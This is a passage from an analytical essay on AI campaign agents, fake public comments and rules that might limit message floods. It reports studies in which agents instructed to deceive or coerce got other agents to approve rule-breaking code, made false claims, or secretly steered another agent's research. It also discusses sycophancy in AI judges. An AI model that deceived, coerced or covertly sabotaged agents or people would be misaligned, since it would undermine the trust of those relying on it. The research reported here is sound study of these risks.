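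The evidence for this chase is weak, because most pairs of schedules had only eight runs and the average gain from avoiding the rival was barely distinguishable from zero. But a similar pattern appeared with a second claim and a second network. If the pattern holds up, campaigns have a reason to watch each other and react quickly, which agents could do around the clock.

Neither simulation lets a side send more messages because its rival has done so. A student competition came closer to testing that. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes four weeks in which 108 teams from 18 Australian universities built bots to influence a fictional presidential election. The organisers divided the teams evenly between two candidates and let each team run up to 40 bots on a private social network with 4,000 AI citizens. The bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of all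 content on the network and more than 1,700 for each citizen.

Most teams chose volume over subtlety, as the view that the race harms everyone would predict, but the scoring encouraged this. Teams earned points for likes and reposts, and when a citizen changed its mind, every team whose posts it had recently read got credit, even if that team had done little to cause the change. A public leaderboard ranked all the teams, so even those backing the same candidate were rivals. The volume of posts shows what happens when a platform rewards engagement, but without a comparison election in which only one candidate had bots, nobody can say how much of it came from the contest between the two sides.

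The students had spent weeks building bots, yet only 40% of the 69 who answered thought they could tell another team's bot from a simulated citizen.

### Agents on the same side

AI agents may need less supervision than workers in a troll farm, who need managers to keep them on message. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) had ten campaign agents promote a candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary agents, half of whom already leaned toward the campaign's side. All 50 used Llama 3.3 70B. In one setting, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they also met every five steps to review results and agree on a plan. The researchers ran each setting three times.

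| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Possible links between teammates that they used | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Ordinary agents' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary agents' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Agents supported each other as much when they knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. Planning still helped them reach outsiders, since knowing their teammates produced only about 60% of the extra re-shares that planning did. Orlando and colleagues stress that nobody gave the agents guidelines for coordinating, but their appendix says the prompt that named the teammates also contained explicit instructions to coordinate. Some of the teamwork may therefore have come from following those instructions.

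If the result holds in larger groups, organisations that back the same candidate could end up acting as one without planning together. Their agents would only need to recognise each other. Readers might mistake the many agreeing accounts for independent voices, although the campaign agents' posts were far more alike than those of ordinary agents.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger campaigns, also without an opponent. The team includes Schroeder and Cha, who worked on the *Science* paper about swarms. For each of two campaigns, they compared 13 runs with 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents to 13 matching runs without the agents, using the model Gemma 4 31B. On a scale from 0 to 10, one campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each. The other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

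These shifts are small for a campaign that had one agent for every ten civilians and some contact with about half of them. A further run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents, but without a matching run for comparison, it shows only that the software works at that size.

The civilians did not decide for themselves whether a post had persuaded them. An AI judge rated the post, and a formula then moved the civilian's opinion by

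Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ.

Here p is the judge's rating of the post's persuasiveness, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is how readily the civilian changes opinion. The weight r shrinks when the civilian has seen the post before, λ sets how fast opinions on the topic move, d is the direction of the argument, and γ is the judge's confidence.

Olejnik and colleagues leave counter-campaigns to future work. Their simulation adds up all the pushes, so with this formula a rival campaign that pushed equally hard in the other direction would reverse the sign of d and roughly cancel the first. Adding a rival would therefore be a poor test of whether real campaigns cancel out, unless the formula also changed.

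### When the audience is another agent

An advocacy agent's message may reach another AI before it reaches a person, as already happens with some emails to the US Congress. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well one agent can sway another in five settings, four of which together produced more than 52,000 transcripts. They told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the outcome with runs without that instruction.

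In three of the settings, one agent wanted another to approve something that broke the rules, such as insecure code. Telling the first agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, telling it to persuade raised the rate by 19, and telling it to coerce raised it by 6. The setting closest to a contest between two sides was a negotiation over a meeting time between agents representing different people.

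| Instruction to the first agent | Got its preferred time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36% | 35% |
| Deceive | 70% | 13% |
| Coerce | 54% | 45% |

Without these instructions, the first agent got its preferred time in only 3% of runs. Deception worked best. Persuasion and coercion also won often, but they caused many talks to collapse, leaving both people without a meeting. Most of these collapses happened because the first agent turned down a compromise. The coercion talks allowed fewer turns, which may have raised their failure rate.

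In the approval settings, 57% of the persuasion transcripts contained a false claim, although the agents had instructions not to make things up. The target agents were better at spotting threats than lies. When they refused a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time.

The results also differed greatly between pairs of models. In the fifth setting, two agents shared a research project and one secretly tried to steer the other in an unproductive direction. On average, the steering agent succeeded 21 percentage points more often than chance drift would explain. The increase was over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried this on a copy of itself, while GPT-5.4 had little or no detectable effect. A good result in one setting did not predict a good result in another. In the meeting talks, persuasion usually backfired against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer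 a compromise instead of giving in. A campaign that buys the most persuasive agent may therefore lose its advantage when the other side changes models.

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent can push another towards extremes. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B played a character based on one of 3,309 respondents to a US survey. A second copy talked to it for 30 turns and tried to make one of its beliefs more extreme. The belief was sometimes one the character already cared about, such as that satisfying jobs improve well-being, and sometimes a trivial one, such as that rainy days are more productive than sunny ones.

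Both approaches raised all six measures of extremity, including how much money the character would give to the cause and whether it would go to war. Reinforcing a belief the character already cared about had a larger effect, which spread to related beliefs. If agents that act for people respond the same way, each side would do best to target agents that already agree with it, and rival campaigns would drive their audiences apart instead of cancelling each other out.

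People may respond differently from characters played by a model. In the *Nature* trials, chatbots were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilising supporters, though those trials measured which candidate people preferred, not how extreme their views were. The characters' answers are also hard to take at face value. When a character becomes more willing to go to war over the productivity of rainy days, the model may only be acting out the role it was given.

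To see what agents do after arguing, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had them argue about a controversial topic and then gave them an unrelated job, either writing code or researching a subject on the web. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano.

| Conversation before the job | Average time on web research | Average time on coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Neutral | 61 seconds | 57 seconds |
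| Persuasive | 96 seconds | 28 seconds |

AI agents took 56% longer on web research after persuasion than after a neutral conversation, and half as long on coding. But on both tasks, agents that had heard persuasive arguments behaved much like agents that had talked to nobody. The neutral conversation seems to have changed the agents' behaviour more than the persuasive one did.

Agents increased their web research by similar amounts whether or not they changed their stated view, and the agents that were easiest to persuade did not reliably change their behaviour more. A campaign that counted how many agents said they agreed would therefore learn little about what those agents went on to do for their users. Stated views were also unstable. With no persuasion tactic, GPT-4.1 nano switched sides and stayed there in 52% of trials, and the best tactic raised this only to 69%. Llama 3.1 8B, the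 model that Seckin and colleagues used for both roles, switched in 87% of trials without a tactic, and every tactic lowered that figure.

### An AI judge that hears both sides

An official with thousands of submissions might ask an AI to weigh the two sides' arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 versions of AI judges on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed about every case. Four AI models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides.

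Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. They then reversed the order of the two arguments to see whether the verdict changed. In a separate test, the judge first decided a case without hearing any arguments, then decided it again after hearing one argument for the opposite side. The table shows four of the judges.

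| Judge | Best advocate's wins against the weakest | Verdict changed when the order changed | Verdict changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The other columns suggest that GPT-5 nano couldn't tell which argument was better, even though the first column alone makes it look like the hardest judge for a skilled advocate to sway. It usually gave in to a single argument, and when it heard two, reversing their order changed its verdict about half the time. A judge that hears two arguments has to compare them, rather than just decide whether to accept one. Carro and colleagues likewise found that debate did not help weaker AI models.

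Hearing both sides removed one source of error, sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), because when two advocates disagree, there is no single user to agree with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it saw only an opposing argument, but in 55% when it also saw its own earlier verdict and a user arguing against it. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy.

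When the best advocate faced the weakest, even the more capable judges in the table favoured the best more than 70% of the time. A lobby group that expected an AI to read its submission would have good reason to pay for a better agent, and so would its opponents. Because the cases had no agreed answer, the experiment can't show whether the better-argued side was more often right.

### How well simulated audiences stand in for people

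Nasim and Fay cite a comparison, covering more than 100 topics, in which groups of language models playing people converged more than human groups did. The narrowing of opinion in their own simulation may therefore come from the models rather than the campaigns. The agents' starting opinions were also artificial. When the researchers let the agents choose their own in a pilot, every agent hedged and scored zero, so the researchers had to assign each one an attitude.

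The agents in Nasim and Fay's simulation also read every campaign message addressed to them and every statement by the agents they followed, whereas few voters even reply to a campaign's texts. An audience with unlimited attention can't suffer from crowding, which is central to the argument that the race harms everyone. The simulation could therefore show that campaigns cancel out and still omit the main harm they cause.

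Influence also lasted longer in the simulation than it does in people. The campaigns' effects did not shrink during the eight quiet rounds, while only about a third of the chatbots' effect on people in the *Nature* study remained after a month. A round has no fixed length in days, so the two can't be compared exactly. But a simulation in which influence doesn't fade will overstate the value of an early lead.

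Simulating more civilians does not solve these problems, because even 10,000 civilians share the same blind spots and habits if they all run on one model. Olejnik and colleagues therefore treat each run, rather than each civilian, as one observation, and say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

Most of this research also has only one side trying to influence anyone. The exceptions with an audience are the Red and Blue game, Nasim and Fay's simulation and the student competition, but none of them compares how much a side sends with and without a rival. That comparison would need campaigns that choose their own volume, readers who can ignore them, and preferably some human readers. Until someone runs it, the claim that rival agents drive each other to send more rests on the contest models and on the behaviour of the people who deploy the agents.

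## Do genuine voices and public trust survive the volume?

Unlike simulated readers, officials who run public consultations have limited attention, and outsiders can count the comments they receive. The largest number came in a dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal rules that stopped providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, and people on both sides cheated on a huge scale.

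### How each side filled the net neutrality docket

New York Attorney General Letitia James published her office's investigation in May 2021. Its main finding was that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

| Who submitted the fake comments | Position | Number | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms hired by the broadband industry | For repeal | over 8.5 million | $4.2 million |
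| A 19-year-old student in California | Against repeal | 7.7 million | Not known |
| Unidentified | Against repeal | 1.6 million | Not known |

Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, ran the industry's campaign. It hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that these firms were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, they attached people's names to comments without asking them. Some copied names and addresses they had bought or collected months or years earlier, according to the New Statesman (2021), and one used details stolen in a data breach. The coalition paid about 49 cents for each fake comment. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

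The student needed no list of real people because he combined a website that makes up names with a disposable email service, then used software to submit the results, as TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021) describes. His work was easy to spot. An FCC fact sheet from before the vote, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Myth vs. Fact*, reported about 7.6 million identical comments in favour of the existing rules. Nearly all came from 45,001 supposed people with addresses at fakemailgenerator.com, who each submitted the same text 168 times on average. These comments were probably the student's, since the totals closely match his. Another 400,000 comments gave a single address in Russia.

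Neither side needed a language model. Jeff Kao, a data scientist who studied the docket in 2017, found more than a million pro-repeal comments assembled from interchangeable phrases. Fortune (2017) reported that he described the approach as "like mad-libs". A template with ten gaps and four phrases for each gap produces over a million different comments. Software that looks only for identical text would miss them, but Kao's language analysis could detect their shared structure. An essay on Schneier on Security (2021) pointed out that investigators caught the fraud because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce much more convincing comments.

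Roughly 4 million comments, about a fifth of the total, were not among the fakes. Many of those were form letters, which real people can sign sincerely. Techdirt's *98.5% Of Original Comments To The FCC Oppose Killing Net Neutrality* (2017) reported that form letters made up at least 89.8% of the comments against repeal and 99.6% of those in favour. Among the comments that people seemed to have written themselves, 98.5% opposed repeal.

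Analysts could therefore still recover a strong signal from the docket, even though fake comments outnumbered the rest by about four to one. But they first had to remove duplicates, which also discarded everyone who had sincerely signed a form letter. This method was already becoming less reliable. The Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* found similar problems in the commission's previous net neutrality docket, but form letters had become harder to identify by 2017.

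Both sides cheated, but this alone doesn't show that either was responding to the other. The student acted by himself, and the coalition was trying to create a false appearance of public support that it would have wanted anyway.

### What the commission did with the comments

The commission voted for repeal on 14 December 2017. Ajit Pai, its chairman, defended the decision in letters from the FCC (2018) to senators who had asked him to delay the vote. He wrote that the commission does not decide by counting comments, and that submissions under false names had not affected its reasoning. The commission had never required commenters to prove their identity. Its order did not rely on or cite comments that merely stated support or opposition under multiple names. When people complained that someone had used their name, staff invited them to file a statement saying so in the public record.

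Pai had an obvious interest in saying that the fraud made no difference, but US law supports his general point. Ashley Boizelle, a senior FCC lawyer, told the Senate that an agency must respond to significant factual, legal and policy arguments, and that "a rulemaking is not a public opinion survey" (Boizelle, 2019, *Statement of Ashley Boizelle*). Staff use the docket's search tools to find detailed submissions, so a million copies of the same sentence may not stop them from finding an economist's report.

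The outcome also fits this account, since the number of comments did not decide it. The commission repealed the rules, as the industry wanted, even though original comments were overwhelmingly against repeal and fake comments against it outnumbered fake comments for it by about 800,000.

But the same approach gave real people little influence either. Mignon Clyburn, a commissioner who voted to keep the rules, complained in a dissent quoted by Vice that the order cited "not even one consumer comment". A business owner's account of how a slow connection affected her work had no more visible effect on the decision than a comment from one of the student's invented people.

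The vote also doesn't show that the industry wasted its money. According to internal documents Arbel describes, the campaign hoped to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. A chairman who already favours a policy doesn't need comments to persuade him, but apparent public support can make the policy easier to defend, a benefit that counting citations wouldn't detect.

The firms that produced the comments paid more in penalties than the coalition had spent. Three of them, Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence, agreed to pay $4.4 million, and three others later paid $615,000, according to the New York State Office of the Attorney General's *New York Attorney General James Secures $615,000 from Companies*. The attorney general criticised the coalition for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role, but did not find that the broadband companies had direct knowledge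 of fraud or broke New York law.

Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* says that three of the firms had also worked on more than 100 campaigns unrelated to net neutrality, and that the investigation linked them to another million fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

### Counts that anyone could inflate

More than 200 federal agencies take comments through a shared website, regulations.gov. Until September 2026, one person could add almost a million comments to the total shown for a proposal there without writing them. When a commenter attached a file, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation and, if so, how many it represented. The commenter could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the public total.

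Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this loophole on a proposal from the federal Bureau of Land Management. The comment count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. On 4 September the General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, removed the question from the form. Six days later it rewrote the label on the count but left the old totals in place.

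| Proposal | Comments received, as displayed | Comments posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's test |
| Rules for federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably inflation |
| Safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably inflation |
| Protection of US waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | One letter posted for each mass campaign |

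Journalists reported an inflated total of about 500,000 comments on the grants proposal, around three times the number the agency had posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove who inflated the other totals, or that anyone did, but aircraft safety orders usually draw only a handful of comments. In a random sample of 300 proposals closed since January 2025, most displayed totals were close to the number of comments posted.

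The false totals misled outsiders about how many people cared, but they did not hide any genuine comments because they gave officials nothing extra to read. If a website accepts a made-up number, a side that only wants to appear to have mass support does not need agents or stolen names.

Real growth in comments has been large too. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted an average of 279,000 published comments a year on regulations.gov from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The 2008 to 2015 average was already about six times that of 2000 to 2007. Because the growth was well under way before chatbots, the trend alone is not evidence that AI is flooding agencies. The growth is also concentrated in a few controversial proposals, so someone who comments on an ordinary technical rule still competes with few others for an official's attention.

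### Local decisions in California and Ohio

Volume may matter more where officials treat public opposition as a reason in itself to reject a proposal. In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution agency considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The agency received more than 20,000 emails against the plan, while a typical item draws fewer than ten. The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five, so two members could have reversed the result by switching their votes.

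Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertises AI-powered advocacy, to organise the emails. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The evidence does not fully support the headline. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, although his company offers AI-personalised messages.

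The emails had other suspicious features. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, but only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of emails sent without the named person's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

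Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was speaking in a sponsored article and had a service to promote. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. In March 2026, CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* reported that state lawmakers had asked for an investigation.

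Ohio had far fewer suspected fake comments. Open Road Renewables wanted to build Crossroads Solar, a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County. *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that one of the company's executives reviewed the public comments and found at least 34 objections from people who had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. One objector insisted that "REAL PEOPLE THAT LIVE HERE" did not want the project. Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project* adds that reporters could match only one of the names they checked to public records, and that person's email address didn't work. The developer had a reason to discredit its opponents, and a missing record doesn't prove that someone is invented. Nothing reported shows that AI wrote these comments.

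In March 2026, the Ohio Power Siting Board refused a permit for a large solar farm. Kowalski reports in *Ohio Blocks Big Solar Farm, Despite Apparently Fake Public Comments* that the project met every other legal requirement, but the board gave more weight to "consistent and substantial opposition" from local governments and nearby residents. The board acknowledged the suspicious comments and deferred to the local governments, Kowalski adds. Those comments may therefore not have changed the result. The case still weakens the argument that officials respond to reasons rather than to the number of people on each side, because if substantial opposition is itself a reason to refuse a permit, fake opponents add to the case for refusal.

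Fake comments also harm real people who hold the same view. Some Morrow County residents sincerely opposed the solar farm, and the 34 suspect names give its supporters an excuse to dismiss those residents. The executive director of Common Cause Ohio, a group that promotes public participation, wants the state to act. But SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reported in August that regulators had done little.

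In both states, the known suspicions concern only one side of the dispute. They show how a campaign can crowd out or discredit the public, but not that rival campaigns were driving each other to send more messages.

### Real people who write with AI

Using AI to write a comment is different from faking the commenter's identity. The 2017 fraud used millions of false identities without chatbots. A resident who asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a letter is still one real person with one opinion. If AI helps someone who writes poorly in English or has never read a regulation, the official hears from a person who might otherwise have stayed silent.

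*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates that by late 2024, about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was written with AI assistance. Use was slightly higher in areas with less education, which suggests that AI may widen participation. But these complaints came from people who wanted a problem with a financial company fixed. The estimate can't be applied to comments on proposed rules, where a campaign has more reason to recruit senders or invent them.

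Some cases fall between the two. A campaign might get a resident's permission and then have AI write a unique letter in her name. Her name and support are real, but the campaign chose the argument. An official who receives a thousand such letters may wrongly think that a thousand people each arrived at their own reasons.

Officials would find it hard to sort such letters by reading them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model much weaker than today's to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. His paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, reports that these made up 55% of the comments received. People who tried to tell the generated comments from human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss told the agency what he had done and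 withdrew his comments.

For *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent roughly 7,100 US state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3. Legislators answered 17.3% of the human emails and 15.4% of the AI ones, so their offices were spending almost as much effort per message on constituents who didn't exist.

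This makes the legal reply weaker than it was in 2017. An agency that must respond to substance can't safely ignore a million different comments that each seem to make an argument, the way it can ignore a million copies of one sentence. If staff spent one minute on each of 8.5 million unique comments, they would need more than 140,000 hours, or about 70 people working for a year. Software could save most of that time by grouping similar arguments, as long as it didn't hide the one comment with new evidence. Unlike a reader in the congestion model, an agency can't legally stop opening messages.

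### Doubts about genuine people and true claims

There is no before-and-after measure of public trust from the consultations, so the evidence comes from experiments. Several suggest that learning about fakes also makes people doubt real things, though the harm is often limited.

Bots affect how people see other users. In *Exposure to Social Bots Amplifies Perceptual Biases and Regulation Propensity* (2023), Yan and colleagues found that people already overestimated how common bots were, and did so even more after exposure to them. Suspicion can also follow political lines. In *Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!* (2021), Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge 24 Twitter accounts. Participants who knew Twitter well rated accounts they disagreed with as more bot-like, whether or not the accounts were real, but those less familiar with it did not. The study is small, but it supports the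 fear that each side will mistake the other's genuine supporters for machines.

Warnings about misinformation can reduce belief in true claims as well as false ones. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones.

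*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports a study of 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated", even if the headlines were true or written by a human. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision. A resident who discloses that a chatbot helped with her letter might therefore lose some credibility.

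People may still be able to tell true news from false when a larger share of it is false. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (2024), Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83% in experiments with 2,735 Americans. Those who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards and became more overconfident, but they were just as good at telling true headlines from false ones, and their ratings of how accurate headlines were did not change. The result is mixed for warranted trust, because people grew more distrustful of the news in general but did not start rejecting individual true headlines.

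When people know that fakes exist, wrongdoers can also benefit by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using five experiments with over 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and worked better than apologising or staying silent.

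In experiments, false denials worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media. The experiments predate the most convincing AI video, so video may no longer offer the same protection. Comment dockets and campaign texts are almost entirely written, and false denials worked against written material.

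## Which rules could slow the race?

Neither side wants to be the first to stop using agents. But in the earlier deploy-or-refrain game, each side gets 50 if neither deploys agents and 30 if both do, so both could gain from a rule that binds them equally.

A ban on deploying works only if it makes deploying no longer worthwhile. Deploying earns a side 10 more than refraining, so an expected penalty above 10 would be enough. If a regulator caught half of all violations, the fine would need to be just over 20. If it caught one in twenty, the fine would need to exceed 200, twice the value of the prize.

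A side that expects to stay ahead has less reason to agree to a truce. If its agents are so good that its rival stays out, it gets 60 by deploying alone, and a truce would cut that to 50. Axios reported that Republican campaigns were adopting AI faster than Democratic ones in 2026, so a limit would have hurt one party more than the other. Schroeder and colleagues add that political elites are often prolific sources of misleading material and may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. Agreement should be easier when neither party knows who will have the better agents at the next election.

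### Charging for messages

Anderson and de Palma found that a small charge on sending can help when readers receive more messages than they open. The charge makes the least keen senders drop out. If those senders also had the least to tell the reader, the average message improves and she opens more messages. The table applies this to the earlier example of a town councillor, in which 100 groups might each send her one message at a cost of 75 cents.

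| Charge added to each message | Messages she receives | Messages she reads | Her net benefit | Keenest group's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 30 | $9 | $3.00 |
| $3.00 | 50 | about 38 | $14 | $3.75 |
| $5.25 | 40 | 40 | $16 | $4.00 |
| $7.25 | 20 | 20 | $14 | $2.00 |

A $3 charge stops 30 groups from writing, but the councillor reads more messages than before. The keenest group gains even after paying, because its chance of being read doubles. A charge above $5.25 does harm because it keeps out messages she would have been glad to read.

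Groups with less at stake lose from the $3 charge unless they get some of the money back. If the council shared the $150 raised equally among all 100 groups, including those that didn't write, every group would be better off than before.

Van Zandt reached a similar result in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, a model in which senders choose whom to contact. When sending is cheap, raising its cost benefits most receivers. It also benefits every sender if the money is returned to senders as fixed payments, or if senders know enough about who would be interested. A cycling club and a gardening society would each stop writing to people who care only about the other's subject, so interested people would be more likely to notice their messages. Rival campaigns would gain less, because they want to reach the same undecided voters.

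In the Tullock contest, where volume decides the winner, a charge per message reduces how many messages each side sends without changing how much it spends. Suppose a message costs one cent and a regulator adds a nine-cent charge. Each side still spends $250,000, but it sends 2.5 million messages instead of 25 million, and 90% of the money goes to the public instead of to vendors. Evenly matched sides keep even odds. But if one side's messages originally cost half a cent and its rival's cost one cent, the charge cuts the first side's chance of winning from 67% to 51%, so the side with cheaper agents has a reason to oppose it.

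Charging people to send messages can backfire if the least keen senders have the most useful things to say. Anderson and de Palma show that the reader may then open fewer messages, which drives away more senders, until almost no one sends messages. Public consultations face this risk because a resident who knows that a junction floods may gain little personally from reporting it.

Some evidence suggests that real senders respond to prices. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) cites an experiment in which charging for email made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages. But recipients didn't take a paid stamp as a sign that a message was valuable. Senders could also avoid a tax by moving abroad, hijacking other people's computers or switching to an untaxed channel.

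Loder and colleagues prefer an "attention bond", money that a stranger must risk to make first contact. The recipient sets the amount and decides whether to keep it, so a sender who expects the message to be welcome risks little. In Wisconsin, where about 1.1 million people received texts and 10,000 replied, a 10-cent bond would have cost the committee about $109,000 if everyone who didn't reply had kept it. But recipients can keep the money even if they valued the message, and supporters of the other candidate would have an extra reason to do so.

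Platforms could set the price of sending a message. Anderson and de Palma found that a profit-seeking platform would charge enough to end the congestion, because senders pay more for messages that someone is sure to read. But the platform would ignore how much the messages annoy people. Individuals who set their own prices tend to charge too much.

### Letting people opt out

An opt-out list lets each person decide whether to receive messages. Loder and colleagues report that the American do-not-call and do-not-fax registries held over 100 million numbers by August 2005. The do-not-call list applies to telemarketers, not to political campaigns.

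Anderson and de Palma found that a do-not-call list is better than a ban, because people who want the calls still get them, but that too many people opt out. Suppose a household receives 100 calls a year, gains $20 in total from the ones it answers, and brings the callers $30. It will opt out if the annoyance exceeds 20 cents per call. But because the callers also gain, the calls are worthwhile overall unless the annoyance exceeds 50 cents per call.

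This objection is weaker for political campaigns. A shop and its customer can both gain from a sale, but one campaign's gain from winning a vote is its rival's loss. Society therefore loses less when a voter refuses both sides' texts.

Opt-out lists may increase the number of messages sent to people who don't join them. Anderson and de Palma note that if those who opt out were unlikely to respond anyway, each remaining person becomes more valuable to senders. An opt-out list for political texts could therefore lead competing agents to focus on the voters most willing to talk.

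### Capping what each person can send

A cap per person works only if one person can't pose as many people. Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person, ideally without revealing which one. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but not a complete solution. Millions of people lack identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms let verified people post anonymously and recheck them periodically.

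arXiv, an online repository where researchers share papers before peer review, has tried a cap. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions almost doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Since 1 October, nobody has been able to submit more than two papers a month, a limit that Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026), who criticises the policy, adds that rejected papers count towards the limit and that each person can have only three submissions active at once.

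Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But the daily rate rose by only about 1% from September, which is a day shorter, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is not enough to tell whether the cap caused the slowdown.

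The cap limits how much one submitter can add, but not how many people submit. At two papers each, about 21,000 people could account for October's total. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the submitter rather than to every author, so members of large collaborations can take turns. Counting each paper against every author's limit would prevent this, but a supervisor's other papers could then stop a student from submitting.

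Avasthi objects that the pace of science now depends on how much volunteers can moderate instead of how much research people do. arXiv had already tried checking quality instead of quantity. Singh (2025) reports that from 31 October 2025 arXiv required computer scientists to show that their review articles and position papers had passed peer review and been accepted by a journal or conference. That shifts the screening to journals and conferences, which also have to deal with AI-generated papers.

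A cap would be harder to enforce in a comment docket, where commenters don't have to prove who they are. In the 2017 net neutrality docket, 7.6 million identical comments came from 45,001 supposed people. A limit of two comments per person would have cut that to about 90,000, but the person responsible could easily have used his software to generate more names. Requiring proof of personhood would have stopped him, but it wouldn't stop a campaign that persuades real people to sign letters written by AI.

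### Detecting coordinated accounts

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be a coincidence, and to allow public audits of the results. Platforms would check who is behind the posts rather than what they say, so nobody would have to decide which opinions are true. The researchers expect this to make AI swarms more expensive to run but not to eliminate them, because operators can train agents to imitate a grassroots movement.

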